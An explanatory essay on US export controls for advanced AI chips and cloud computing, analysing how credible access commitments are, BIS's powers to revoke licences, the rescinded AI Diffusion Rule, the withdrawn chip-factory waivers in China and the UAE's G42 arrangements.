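# Binding commitments in export controls for advanced AI chips and cloud access

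## How access to AI chips is promised, and what makes a promise costly to withdraw

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country and who may receive them. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI). These chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, do huge numbers of calculations in parallel, which is most of the work of training or running an AI model. A chip that trains a medical model can also be used by a weapons laboratory or an intelligence service. US officials want above all to keep the best chips from China's armed forces. The controls reach well beyond China because a chip sold to another country can be shipped on to China or used by Chinese users over the internet.

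Countries that want large AI data centres often need American permission repeatedly, because they build over several years and chips age fast. Governments and firms have responded with access commitments, which are promises that a partner will be able to obtain, or keep using, controlled chips or cloud computing. In return, partners give security assurances about how they will guard the chips, who may use them and where the chips may go. A recipient that breaks its assurances risks penalties and the loss of its supply, but the US government can usually stop deliveries when it chooses and legally owe nothing. An access commitment is therefore worth roughly as much as the supplier would lose by withdrawing it.

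### The agency, the rules, and buying as against renting

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The regulations cover "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. They place high-performance AI chips and the servers that contain them in a separate category called advanced computing items. Exports of these items can be permitted in several ways. An export licence covers a particular export or set of exports. A licence exception is a standing rule under which qualifying exports need no individual licence. BIS can also approve a named foreign facility in advance as a validated end user (VEU).

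The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750* sets out a licensing procedure that already allows security assurances to be exchanged for access. BIS has 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State may also review it. The 90-day period can stop if BIS would have to refuse the application without an assurance from the buyer's government about the end use. The Secretary of State then asks that government for the assurance, and BIS is to issue the licence within five days of receiving it. BIS also relies on what the applicant tells it, and a false statement on a material point makes the licence void from the day of issue.

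A foreign customer can buy chips or rent their use. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) compares two projects in Saudi Arabia, one of each kind. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, plans an "AI Zone" for the state-owned company Humain and will operate it with AWS servers and services. Humain has also agreed to buy Nvidia chips for data centres that it will run itself. If relations soured, AWS could switch off the rented capacity from its own control systems. Nobody could remotely switch off an ordinary purchased chip in Humain's building, though Humain would still depend on its supplier for spare parts, software and the next generation of chips. Renting therefore gives the supplier more control and the customer less secure access. It also involves two promises, because the customer relies on a contract with the cloud provider, and a provider that puts chips abroad relies on permission from BIS.

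### Eight forms of promise

Promises of access range from a remark at a press conference to a ratified treaty. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest under US law and practice.

| Form | Who can undo it | How fast | What the partner is owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | The speaker or a successor | At once | Nothing |
| Memorandum or joint declaration | Either government | At once, or after any notice period in the text | Nothing in law |
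| Export licence | BIS | At once, without notice | Nothing from BIS |
| Regulation | BIS, by issuing another rule | The day the new rule takes effect | Nothing |
| Commercial contract | Either party, by its terms or by breach; the government, by forbidding delivery | As the contract provides; a ban works at once | Refund or damages from the other party, unless the contract excuses it |
| Executive agreement | The president, under its withdrawal terms | Usually after a notice period | Performance under international law until withdrawal; money only if the text provides for it |
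| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Usually months or years | Whatever the statute grants |
| Treaty | In US practice usually the president, under its withdrawal terms | Often six or twelve months | Performance until withdrawal, and any remedy both sides have accepted |

A memorandum of this kind records political intent but creates no duty under international law. An executive agreement does create such a duty, even though the president concludes it without the Senate's consent. Neither an executive agreement nor a treaty fully protects the partner from Congress, because a later statute overrides both inside the United States. The United States still owes its duty to the partner, but American officials will follow the statute.

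The order in the table is only rough, and commercial contracts fit it worst. A contract can strongly bind the company that signed it, but it gives the buyer no protection against BIS, which isn't a party to it. Sales contracts also commonly excuse a seller whose government forbids the delivery, so if the licence is easy to withdraw, even a buyer with an excellent contract may have no claim against anyone.

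A promise set in statute is harder to withdraw because statutes are hard to change. The economist Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, used the American executive and legislature as an example. An executive free to strike any deal may be unable to hold a position because its partners expect it to give way. If the law constrains the executive and Congress clearly won't meet in time to change it, the position is firm and the other side can see that. Schelling was writing about demands, but the same reasoning applies to supply, since a president who needs a new act of Congress to stop a shipment has made a stronger promise than one who needs only a letter from BIS.

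### How BIS takes a permission back

In practice, most access to controlled chips depends on licences and regulations, which the table shows as decided by BIS alone. Under Part 750, all licences are "subject to revision, suspension, or revocation, in whole or in part, without notice". BIS may stop a transaction at any stage, and if the goods are already at sea, it may order the carrier to return them or unload them at any port of call.

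An exporter can meet every condition of its licence and still lose it because US relations with the buyer's country have changed. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2011) amended the provision, it explained that its power extended beyond actual and impending violations to transactions in which the United States might later acquire an interest, including a foreign policy interest.

An applicant has more procedural protection than a licensee. Before BIS refuses an application, it must send written notice of the legal basis for refusal, and the applicant has 20 days to reply and may later appeal. Part 750 contains no such steps before BIS revokes a licence, even if the buyer has already begun construction.

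In May 2025 BIS used this power on a large scale. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Halting Many China-Related Exports With More to Come, Sources Say* (2025), the agency was sending companies letters that suspended existing licences for exports to China, and had told other companies to expect one. A trade consultant with several affected clients said the suspensions even covered "deemed export" licences, which let a foreign employee work with controlled technology inside the United States. The account relies on unnamed sources and BIS did not comment, but it shows how the agency can suspend a licence by letter, without a hearing or a published rule.

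BIS can also revise, suspend or revoke licence exceptions without notice for reasons of national security or foreign policy, according to *Restrictions on all License Exceptions* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. The State Department may revoke arms export licences without prior notice on similar grounds, according to the arms rules on FindLaw, so chips are not a special case.

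The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its authority, frees it from nearly all the constraints that most American agencies face when they change a regulation. Those agencies must publish a draft rule, invite comments, and then wait before the final version takes effect, and a company that objects can sue. The act's section on *Administrative procedure* in the U.S. Code exempts export-control functions from the general rules on notice, comment, hearings and judicial review, with two exceptions that concern penalties. A company may still argue that BIS exceeded its statute or breached the Constitution, but that case is far harder to win. The president must notify one Senate committee and one House committee before amending the EAR and explain why, but the section gives the committees no power to delay or block the change.

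The older export statute contained the same exemption, but in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, Congress also said it intended the public to have a meaningful chance, so far as practicable, to comment on new controls before they took effect. The matching section of the 2018 Act has no such statement. The older law also once gave some protection to contracts already signed.

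The exemption applies whether BIS is loosening controls or tightening them. BIS loosened its controls on the United Arab Emirates (UAE) without a comment period, in a rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, four days before it was published (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register). *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (Squire Patton Boggs, 2026) points out that BIS can revise those approvals on the same basis.

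Some access depends on enforcement guidance, which is even easier to withdraw than a regulation. The EAR still contain a worldwide licence requirement for the most advanced AI chips. BIS has announced in guidance that it enforces the requirement only for certain groups of countries, and for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Many buyers elsewhere therefore receive chips without a licence, but BIS could start enforcing the requirement against them without amending the rule.

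### What the wording adds or takes away

Two documents of the same legal form can promise very different things. "Will authorize" creates a firm duty in a binding agreement, but diplomats often write "will" in a memorandum because they reserve "shall" for treaties. A reader therefore has to know the form of the document to tell whether the verb creates a duty.

A promise is easier to rely on if an outsider can see when it has been broken. The phrase "intends to" weakens a promise in any document, because a government's intentions can change. In the UAE rule, BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" certain licence applications involving the Emirati company MGX. It could refuse one of them and still maintain that the review had been favourable. Schelling described the same problem in the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Europe after the Second World War. In 1950 the agency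 in charge announced that it would give larger allotments to countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. Because it had not fixed the base figures, no country could check whether its allotment contained a reward or a penalty, and Schelling wrote that the plan "suffered from implausibility".

A supplier may undo its entire promise of chips by adding the seemingly harmless phrase "subject to applicable law". Applicable law includes BIS's power to revoke any licence without notice, so the promise holds only until BIS decides otherwise.

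Chavez cites reports of a preliminary deal under which the UAE might import up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. The words "up to" make this figure mainly a cap for the UAE, since exporting no chips at all would be consistent with that wording.

Other clauses govern how access ends. A notice period delays the end, but whether that helps depends on the delivery schedule. If shipments are yearly, six months' notice may save one delivery or none. An expiry clause ends a permission on a set date unless someone acts to extend it. Export licences routinely include one. They generally last four years, though BIS will consider a longer term for a multi-year project. Expiry is politically convenient because no one is obviously responsible for it, whereas revocation requires an official to make a decision and perhaps defend it.

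Compensation clauses usually commit the supplier, in effect, to deliver or pay rather than guaranteeing delivery, so the buyer should ask whether the payment would cover its losses. Arbitration clauses determine who decides whether a breach has occurred, which matters a good deal when the alternative is the supplier's own government or courts. Both kinds of clause can also protect the supplier. According to Chavez, the security agreement between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London. The agreement's main purpose is to hold G42 to its security assurances, and it places no corresponding duty on BIS to continue allowing chip exports.

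### Why a supplier might keep a promise it could break

Access commitments can have value even if BIS can revoke almost anything, because a supplier can be legally free to break a promise and still lose by doing so. The theory of credible commitment deals with how a party can arrange in advance to be worse off if it breaks its promise.

Schelling noted that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. A company that no one could sue would find it hard to borrow or sign a contract, because its partners could not enforce its promises. The right to be sued is therefore the power to make a promise, which a party needs whenever an agreement leaves it with some reason to cheat. By this standard, when the 2018 Act shielded BIS from most lawsuits, it also removed one way for BIS to make its promises credible.

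Where courts are unavailable, a party may pledge its reputation. Schelling argued that this requires others to be able to see both the promise and the outcome, so a secret assurance puts very little reputation at stake. There must also be later dealings in which a damaged reputation would hurt. The United States easily meets this second condition because it negotiates over chips with many countries at once, and each can watch how it treats the others. But if it breaks a promise to one partner, it can make the others less likely to expect the same treatment by insisting that the partner was a special case.

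An older way to make a promise credible is to offer a hostage, which in the economics of contracts means something valuable that a party stands to lose if the deal breaks down. Williamson (1983) observed in *Credible Commitments* that credible commitments appear mainly together with irreversible, specialised investments, and described them as reciprocal acts that safeguard a relationship. A Gulf state that builds a data centre around one company's chips has made such an investment, but only the state stands to lose it. The data centre therefore makes the buyer's loyalty more believable but not the supplier's, and it may even tempt the supplier to take advantage of a partner that cannot easily leave. To support an access commitment, the hostage has to be something the supplier would not want to lose, such as a factory in the partner's country or the partner's investments in the United States.

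*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can back up their words. They can sink costs by spending money in advance, as when they mobilise troops, or tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through, for instance by speaking so publicly that voters would punish a retreat. In Fearon's game model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. Slantchev, a political scientist, objected that the division is too sharp because a military move can do both.

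Hand-tying is generally more useful to a chip buyer than money the supplier has already spent. Spent money shows that the supplier was serious at the time, but it gives the supplier no reason to deliver in the third year, whereas a penalty for stopping still does. One act can both spend money and tie hands, as in Slantchev's cases. A chipmaker that opens a repair centre abroad has paid for the building and will also lose the centre's income if it leaves.

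Fearon's point that voters may see a leader who backs down from a threat as weak applies less well to promises of chip access. A president who stops chips from going abroad may look strong, particularly if members of Congress had opposed the sale. Breaking an access commitment can therefore do a president little political harm at home, or even help, unless chipmakers and cloud companies with sales at stake object loudly enough.

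Scholars who study the design of international agreements compare them on three properties: how far they oblige the parties, how precise they are, and how far they delegate disputes to a third party such as a court. "Hard" law scores high on all three, or at least on obligation and delegation, while "soft" law is weaker on one or more. The legal scholar Guzman finds it odd that states so often choose soft law or omit any means of settling disputes, because international law already has few means of enforcement and these choices make a promise even less credible.

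One reason governments choose soft agreements is that they are easier to conclude, limit a government's sovereignty less, and leave room to adjust when the future is uncertain. That uncertainty is very large for AI chips. A government that promised today to supply "the most advanced chips" in four years would be committing to supply hardware whose military uses it cannot assess. A looser promise suits it better, and a partner in a hurry may accept one.

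The common condition behind these theories fits in a line. Let *G* be what the supplier gains by breaking the promise. Let *L*, *F*, *R* and *P* be the legal, financial, reputational and domestic political costs of doing so. The promise holds while

*G* < *L* + *F* + *R* + *P*

None of the five terms is fixed. *G* may rise sharply during a war, or after chips are found to have leaked to an embargoed country. The costs count only if they fall on whoever makes the decision. If a government revokes a licence and the chipmaker then owes its customer damages, those damages are a cost to the government only to the extent that it cares about the chipmaker.

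### A hypothetical: four deliveries, stopped after the second

Suppose a foreign company orders 40,000 AI chips at $40,000 each, to be delivered in four yearly batches of 10,000. Each batch costs $400 million, and the whole order costs $1.6 billion. BIS issues one licence for the full quantity and value, valid for the usual four years. The buyer builds a data centre large enough for all 40,000 chips, but BIS revokes the licence after the second delivery.

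The buyer loses the 20,000 undelivered chips, and half its building stands empty. The 20,000 chips it already has keep working, though how well they work over time depends on spares and software. Even for the more tightly controlled destinations, the EAR provide licence exceptions for replacement parts and certain software, so BIS could stop new chips and still allow repairs. It could also suspend those exceptions for this buyer. If 5 per cent of the chips then failed each year and were not replaced, about 17,100 would be running after three years, without software fixes. The buyer's security assurances would remain in force after the licence ended, including conditions on resale and use of the installed chips. If the company had rented the same capacity from a cloud provider, it might have lost all of it on the first day.

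In a simplified example, the government and the chipmaker act as a single supplier. Stopping deliveries is worth $500 million to the supplier in political credit and reduced security risk, and it can sell the remaining chips elsewhere at the same price. But it also expects to lose $200 million from damage to its reputation and $100 million from trouble at home. Whether the supplier gains overall from stopping then depends on the terms of the contract.

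| Terms for the last two deliveries | Gain from stopping | Cost of stopping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays on delivery | $500 million | $300 million | Supplier stops |
| Buyer has prepaid $800 million; no refund | $1,300 million | $300 million | Supplier stops |
| Buyer has prepaid; full refund | $500 million | $300 million | Supplier stops |
| Supplier owes $15,000 for each undelivered chip | $500 million | $600 million | Supplier delivers |

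Prepayment leaves the buyer worse off if the supplier can stop deliveries and keep the money. A refund clause only removes that disadvantage. Compensation on top of the refund makes the promise more costly to withdraw. At $15,000 for each of 20,000 chips, it adds $300 million to the supplier's cost of stopping.

Compensation deters the government from revoking the licence only if the government itself guarantees the payment or values the chipmaker's loss nearly as highly as its own. If the two are again treated as separate parties and the chipmaker alone owes the compensation, the government's own costs return to $300 million and it revokes the licence. The chipmaker may then invoke a clause that excuses it when its government forbids delivery, leaving the buyer with no compensation.

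The yearly schedule also helps somewhat. Schelling recommended dividing a large bargain into small consecutive ones, so that each side can test the other's good faith while risking no more than one instalment. A buyer that pays on delivery gets much of this benefit, though it has still sunk money into the building. The schedule is weakest before the fourth and last delivery, when only 10,000 chips are outstanding, compensation has shrunk to $150 million, and the total cost of stopping is $450 million. The supplier will still deliver if its gain from stopping has also shrunk because fewer chips are at stake, but not if that gain is mostly political and remains at $500 million. A follow-on order or a long support contract helps because it gives the supplier something to lose after the last delivery.

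Real agreements seldom come with such figures, and governments do not publish what they would gain by breaking their word. We can still make the same assessment, though less exactly, by asking four questions about each case. Who made the promise, a government that controls the licence or a company that needs one? What form does the promise take, and how is it worded? What was it given in exchange for, whether money, investment or security assurances? And what would the party able to break the promise lose by doing so?

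## Two permissions the United States withdrew: the AI Diffusion Rule and the chip-factory waivers

In 2025 BIS withdrew two permissions that it had written into its own regulations. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS abandoned after four months, had set out roughly how many AI chips most countries could expect to buy up to 2027. The chip-factory waivers had let Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC bring American chipmaking equipment into their plants in China without a licence for each purchase. BIS could end both permissions without anyone else's agreement and owed nobody anything for doing so, but it treated the two sets of partners differently.

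### Who could buy what under the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last full week in office. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to any country, and then set out who could get them more easily. Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips, and BIS wanted to see every transaction that carried this risk. It also wanted the chip clusters that can train the most advanced AI models to be in countries where theft or diversion was less likely. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May.

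BIS sorted countries into three groups. Companies from the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain and Germany, could buy chips without limit inside that group. China, other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau remained under strict controls. All other countries, including Poland, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, received allocations of computing power. The table gives the terms for the allies and this middle group, with the allocations converted into equivalent numbers of Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip of the time.

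| Buyer | What it could obtain | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Company from the allied group, buying for use there | No limit, no licence | Certify that it will not pass the chips to outsiders or rent them enough power to train the most advanced models |
| Small buyer in the middle group | About 1,700 chips a year, no licence | Certify that it is within the limit |
| Other buyer in the middle group | Licences, normally approved until its country reaches about 50,000 chips for 2025–2027 | Show a firm purchase order |
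| The same buyer, if its government has given the United States security assurances | As above, but up to about 100,000 chips for the country | The government's assurances |
| National VEU | About 320,000 chips per company in each country by 2027 | Pass a security review |
| Universal VEU (companies from the allied group only) | No fixed number, but at most 7% of the company's AI computing power in any one country outside the group, and 25% in all of them | Pass a security review |

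BIS set the allocations in a unit called total processing performance (TPP). To find a chip's TPP, one multiplies the trillions of operations it can perform each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832. Each country in the middle group had an allocation of 790 million TPP for the three years, which comes to

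790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rounds this to 50,000. More powerful chips would have used up the allocation faster. Nvidia's later B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the same country could have bought only about 22,000 of them. BIS began counting exports against the allocation on 13 January, four months before exporters had to comply.

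A government could double its country's allocation, gaining up to 50,000 more chips, by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. According to the White House, such arrangements would align the country's export controls, technology security and clean energy efforts with those of the United States. BIS rarely specifies how much a government will gain from a security assurance, as it did here.

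To become either kind of data-centre VEU, a company had to show that it could meet standards for physical, cyber and personnel security. CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, a copy of the regulations, also includes requirements on compliance with US export law and respect for human rights. A national VEU's chip limit rose each quarter, from about 40,000 in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. BIS set these limits to keep national VEUs about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. A universal VEU could build in most of the world under a single approval, but had to notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new data centre. If the company was American, it also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States.

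These access commitments were unusually precise. BIS had fixed the base figures, promised to publish each country's running total, and told its officials to presume approval until the total reached the cap. A buyer could therefore have checked whether BIS was keeping its word, which Schelling said recipients of Marshall aid could not do. BIS described the schedule for national VEUs as a three-year roadmap that would give industry predictability, and the White House promised universal VEUs their status on a "global and enduring basis". But the licences would generally last one year instead of the usual four, and the scheme was a regulation that BIS could replace whenever it chose.

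### Rescission by press release

On 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the new requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS planned to formalise the rescission by regulation and issue a replacement later, but gave no date for either.

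Several of those countries had complained. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the allied group, which left out Poland, Austria and Portugal, among others. A Polish company could not have used the allied exemption even for a data centre in Berlin, because its headquarters was in Poland. On the day the Biden administration announced the rule, two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected to the limits on some member states and argued that selling chips to the whole EU without those limits would also benefit the United States.

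Before 2025, exporters needed no licence to send advanced chips to ordinary Polish buyers, so rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule helped Poland by removing a new cap. Exports to Saudi Arabia had required a licence since 2023, but under the rule BIS would have presumed approval up to a published figure. After the rescission, the Saudis had to negotiate their own terms without that figure, which gave them a better chance of a large deal but less idea of what BIS would normally approve. The reported preliminary deal with the UAE, also from May 2025, had a ceiling of 500,000 chips a year, about ten times the rule's basic three-year allocation for a country.

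### The rule that stayed on the books

BIS did not publish the promised regulation for another 18 months. Until then, the worldwide licence requirement remained in the EAR, and exporters had to work out from a press release which parts still applied in practice.

The hardest problem concerned Chinese-owned companies outside China. In November 2023 BIS had required a licence to send advanced chips to any company, wherever located, with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement from its old place in the EAR into the new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS then announced that it would not enforce the rule, it was unclear whether an exporter in Malaysia, for example, still needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's local subsidiary. The regulation required one, but that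 provision was now part of the rule that BIS had told its officials not to enforce.

BIS answered a year later in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May. It explained that the licence requirement still applied to these companies because the requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule. The non-enforcement policy covered only the newer requirements based on the country of destination. BIS added that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using or servicing chips they already had.

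The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), traced the confusion to BIS having moved the old requirement and then suspended the rule that contained it. An analysis on the legal site Mondaq warned that exporters might have broken the law unintentionally and suggested that they review recent sales. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) raised the possibility that Chinese firms had bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences in the meantime. Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap, but if there was one, BIS had created it by accident while trying to help other buyers.

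By July 2026 it was clear that BIS was enforcing the licence requirement for two groups of countries. The first was countries under an arms embargo. The second was countries that BIS lists as a concern for national security or missile technology, which include much of the Middle East and Central Asia, unless it also lists them among its close partners. The regulation still required a licence for ordinary buyers in countries such as Poland or Brazil, but BIS did not expect anyone to obtain one.

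### What buyers could rely on

A promise not to enforce a rule leaves the legal duty in place. In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, held that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. The Commerce Department argued that its press release had merely informed the public how it meant to use its discretion. GAO treated the blanket decision to stop enforcing a regulation as itself a rule, because it changed what every exporter had to do in practice. Under the act, an agency must send a new rule to both houses of Congress before it can take effect, and Congress may then vote to reject it. BIS had never sent the press release to Congress, so in GAO's view the non-enforcement policy had not met the legal condition for taking effect.

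GAO cannot make BIS enforce the rule, and BIS kept to its policy of not doing so. But the law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the government has five years to bring a case under the export-control statute. An exporter that shipped chips to Poland without a licence in June 2025 could therefore face a penalty until June 2030, during the next president's term. The exporter could reply that it relied on BIS's public statement, and most officials would probably hesitate to punish it. That is a decent defence for a company already under investigation, but a much weaker basis for a bank to finance a data centre that needs several more years of deliveries.

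The scope of such a promise is also hard to determine, because the agency that made it decides what it covered. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS maintained that Chinese-owned buyers had needed licences all along, and it directed exporters to the procedure for reporting their own violations. Exporters that had interpreted the press release more permissively in 2025 therefore got no transition period.

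On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the worldwide requirement by formally rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS said it had never enforced the rule. Buyers in Poland no longer had to rely on a press release about non-enforcement, because the requirement no longer existed.

Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil fared worse. In the same rule BIS introduced a licence requirement for these five countries because it saw a high risk that chips would be diverted from them. Before 2025 most companies there had bought advanced chips without licences. The caps then applied to them, but they kept buying freely because BIS did not enforce the caps. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS made the text of the new rule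 public on 16 November, which gave buyers three days' warning. American-owned companies are exempt from the licence requirement if the exporter meets reporting requirements. A Malaysian company that wants its own chips now needs a licence, while an American cloud provider can still install chips there and rent them to it, subject to the rule's separate limits on Chinese customers.

The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing in the export-control system. The new rule makes clear what a government might lose by failing to police its companies. Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, which let governments see what they would gain by giving security assurances, it offers no specific number of chips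 for policing them well.

### Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC in China

The October 2022 controls also restricted American chipmaking machines. Samsung produces flash memory in Xi'an, China, and SK hynix, the other large South Korean memory maker, has plants in Wuxi and Dalian. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, produces older kinds in Nanjing. These factories depend on American equipment and a continuing supply of spare parts and software for it. The US government wanted to hold back China's own chipmakers without shutting down plants owned by its allies' companies, so it gave the three firms one-year authorisations.

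In October 2023, as the one-year waivers were ending, South Korea's presidential office announced that Samsung and SK hynix could keep bringing equipment into their Chinese factories indefinitely. They could do so under validated end user (VEU) status, in the general branch of the programme that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later extended to data centres. The two companies' Chinese subsidiaries already had this status, and BIS (2023) revised the list of goods they could receive. TSMC continued on a temporary authorisation until May 2024, when it also obtained VEU status for its Nanjing factory.

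BIS has run the VEU programme since 2007. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and other agencies reviews each applicant, and BIS then lists the approved facility and the permitted goods in the EAR. Any supplier can ship those goods to that facility without its own licence, which helps a factory that buys thousands of parts from many companies. "Indefinitely" meant only that the permission had no end date, and the committee could still remove a name from the list at any time.

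By then the companies had invested heavily in China. Samsung had put well over $20 billion into Xi'an, where by common industry estimates it made more than a third of its flash memory. SK hynix made a similar share of its DRAM, its main type of memory chip, in Wuxi. In 2020 it had also agreed to pay Intel about $9 billion for a flash-memory business that included the Dalian plant. TSMC had originally planned to invest about $3 billion in Nanjing. Most of this money was committed before 2022, so the waivers mainly protected existing investments from the new controls rather than attracting new ones. However, SK hynix completed the Intel purchase in March 2025, while the open-ended permission was in force.

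On 29 August 2025, four days after South Korean President Lee Jae-myung met President Trump in Washington, BIS released its *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025). The rule removed the Samsung and SK hynix subsidiaries from the list of validated end users, along with the Dalian plant, which was still listed under Intel's name. The change would take effect on 31 December, 120 days after formal publication. The rule did not cover TSMC, but the company said a few days later that the US government had told it its Nanjing authorisation would end on the same date.

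BIS gave no reason in the rule beyond the committee's decision. It estimated that suppliers would file 1,000 more licence applications a year, at 29.7 minutes each, or 495 hours of extra work. That estimate covers the time spent filling in the forms but excludes the cost of a production line standing idle while officials consider an application for a spare part.

In a public statement, the Commerce Department called the waivers a loophole left by the Biden administration and complained that they put American-owned chipmakers, which had none, at a disadvantage. It intended to grant licences that would let the waiver holders run their existing plants in China, but not expand capacity or upgrade the technology. A reasonable security argument supports this policy, because a foreign-owned factory in China trains Chinese engineers and could fall under Beijing's control in a crisis. The competition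 argument is a weaker reason for ending a promise to an ally, since the advantage was plain when the United States granted the waivers.

South Korea responded with restraint and did not retaliate. Its industry ministry said it had told the Commerce Department how important the stable operation of the Korean plants was to the world's chip supply, and that it would keep talking to limit the damage. South Korea had no agreement on the waivers that would have let it demand arbitration or payment. It was also negotiating with Washington on the larger issues of tariffs and investment, and an open quarrel could have been expensive.

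The talks produced a partial replacement for the waivers. Just before the deadline, the United States approved equipment shipments to the Samsung and SK hynix plants for 2026, and on 1 January TSMC said that it had received an annual licence for Nanjing. As before, suppliers did not need to apply individually. The approvals cover only 2026, so all three companies need new ones to keep buying American equipment for these factories from January 2027.

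### Notice, compensation and replacement

The factory owners had 120 days' notice, whereas BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule two days before most of it was due to apply. The shorter notice did much less harm because few companies could have built anything in reliance on four-month-old allocations, and most buyers in the middle group were glad to see the caps go. In four months, a working factory can order extra spare parts but often cannot obtain a major machine, which can take half a year or more to arrive. The factory owners also had to wait until the last days of December to learn whether a replacement for the waivers would be ready.

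BIS offered no compensation in either case. Under the AI Diffusion Rule there was hardly anyone to compensate, except perhaps firms that had spent money preparing VEU applications. The factory owners could have suffered large losses, but their waivers had always been administrative permissions, with no agreement on what the United States would pay if it withdrew them. In the earlier inequality, *L* and *F*, the legal and financial costs of breaking the promise, were close to zero.

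The United States still chose to keep the factories running, which suggests that it had other reasons to avoid a stoppage. American toolmakers sell to these plants, and memory chips were already in short supply by late 2025, so a stoppage would have raised prices for American buyers too. Samsung and TSMC were also building factories in Texas and Arizona, and SK hynix planned a plant in Indiana. Those projects come close to the kind of hostage that protects a buyer, because Washington would not want to lose them. No public document connects them to the annual licences, so it is unclear how much they mattered, and they did not stop the United States from withdrawing the open-ended waivers.

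The annual licences that replaced VEU status keep the plants supplied, but they expire unless officials renew them. Under VEU status, shipments continued until the committee decided to stop them, and BIS had to publish its decision. Every year, the United States can now ask for something in return for renewal or tighten the limits on upgrades. The companies must plan factories that will run for decades with permission for only twelve months at a time. They were in the same position in October 2022, but they now also know that an indefinite authorisation can end in just over two years.

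## The United Arab Emirates: from a company agreement to licence-free access

The United States has loosened its chip controls on the UAE, while moving the chip factories in China from open-ended permission to annual licences. It extended the controls to the UAE in 2023 because it feared that China could obtain leading chips through intermediaries. By July 2026, BIS was letting the Emirati government, two Emirati companies and eight American ones receive the same chips in the UAE without a licence. In return, the UAE had given security assurances and promised a very large investment. Access for the two Emirati companies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, is still subject to an expiry clause that takes effect on 6 April 2027.

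G42 is an Abu Dhabi company that builds data centres and AI models. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the president. American officials deciding whether to trust G42 are therefore also deciding how far to trust the UAE government.

### What G42 promised Microsoft

US officials worried most about G42's history with China. Huawei, a Chinese technology company that the United States has blacklisted, had supplied G42 with servers and other data-centre equipment. In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out purchases of Huawei hardware, as Fortune (2023) reported, and accepted responsibility for protecting any data that American partners shared. G42 could have gone back on this public statement at any time.

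G42 took on firmer duties in April 2024, when Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion for a minority stake and a board seat. The two companies signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, though no government was a party to it. Microsoft announced it as an agreement "between G42 and Microsoft", developed in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Those governments received assurances but did not give any. The agreement was binding as a commercial contract, so each company could hold the other to its terms.

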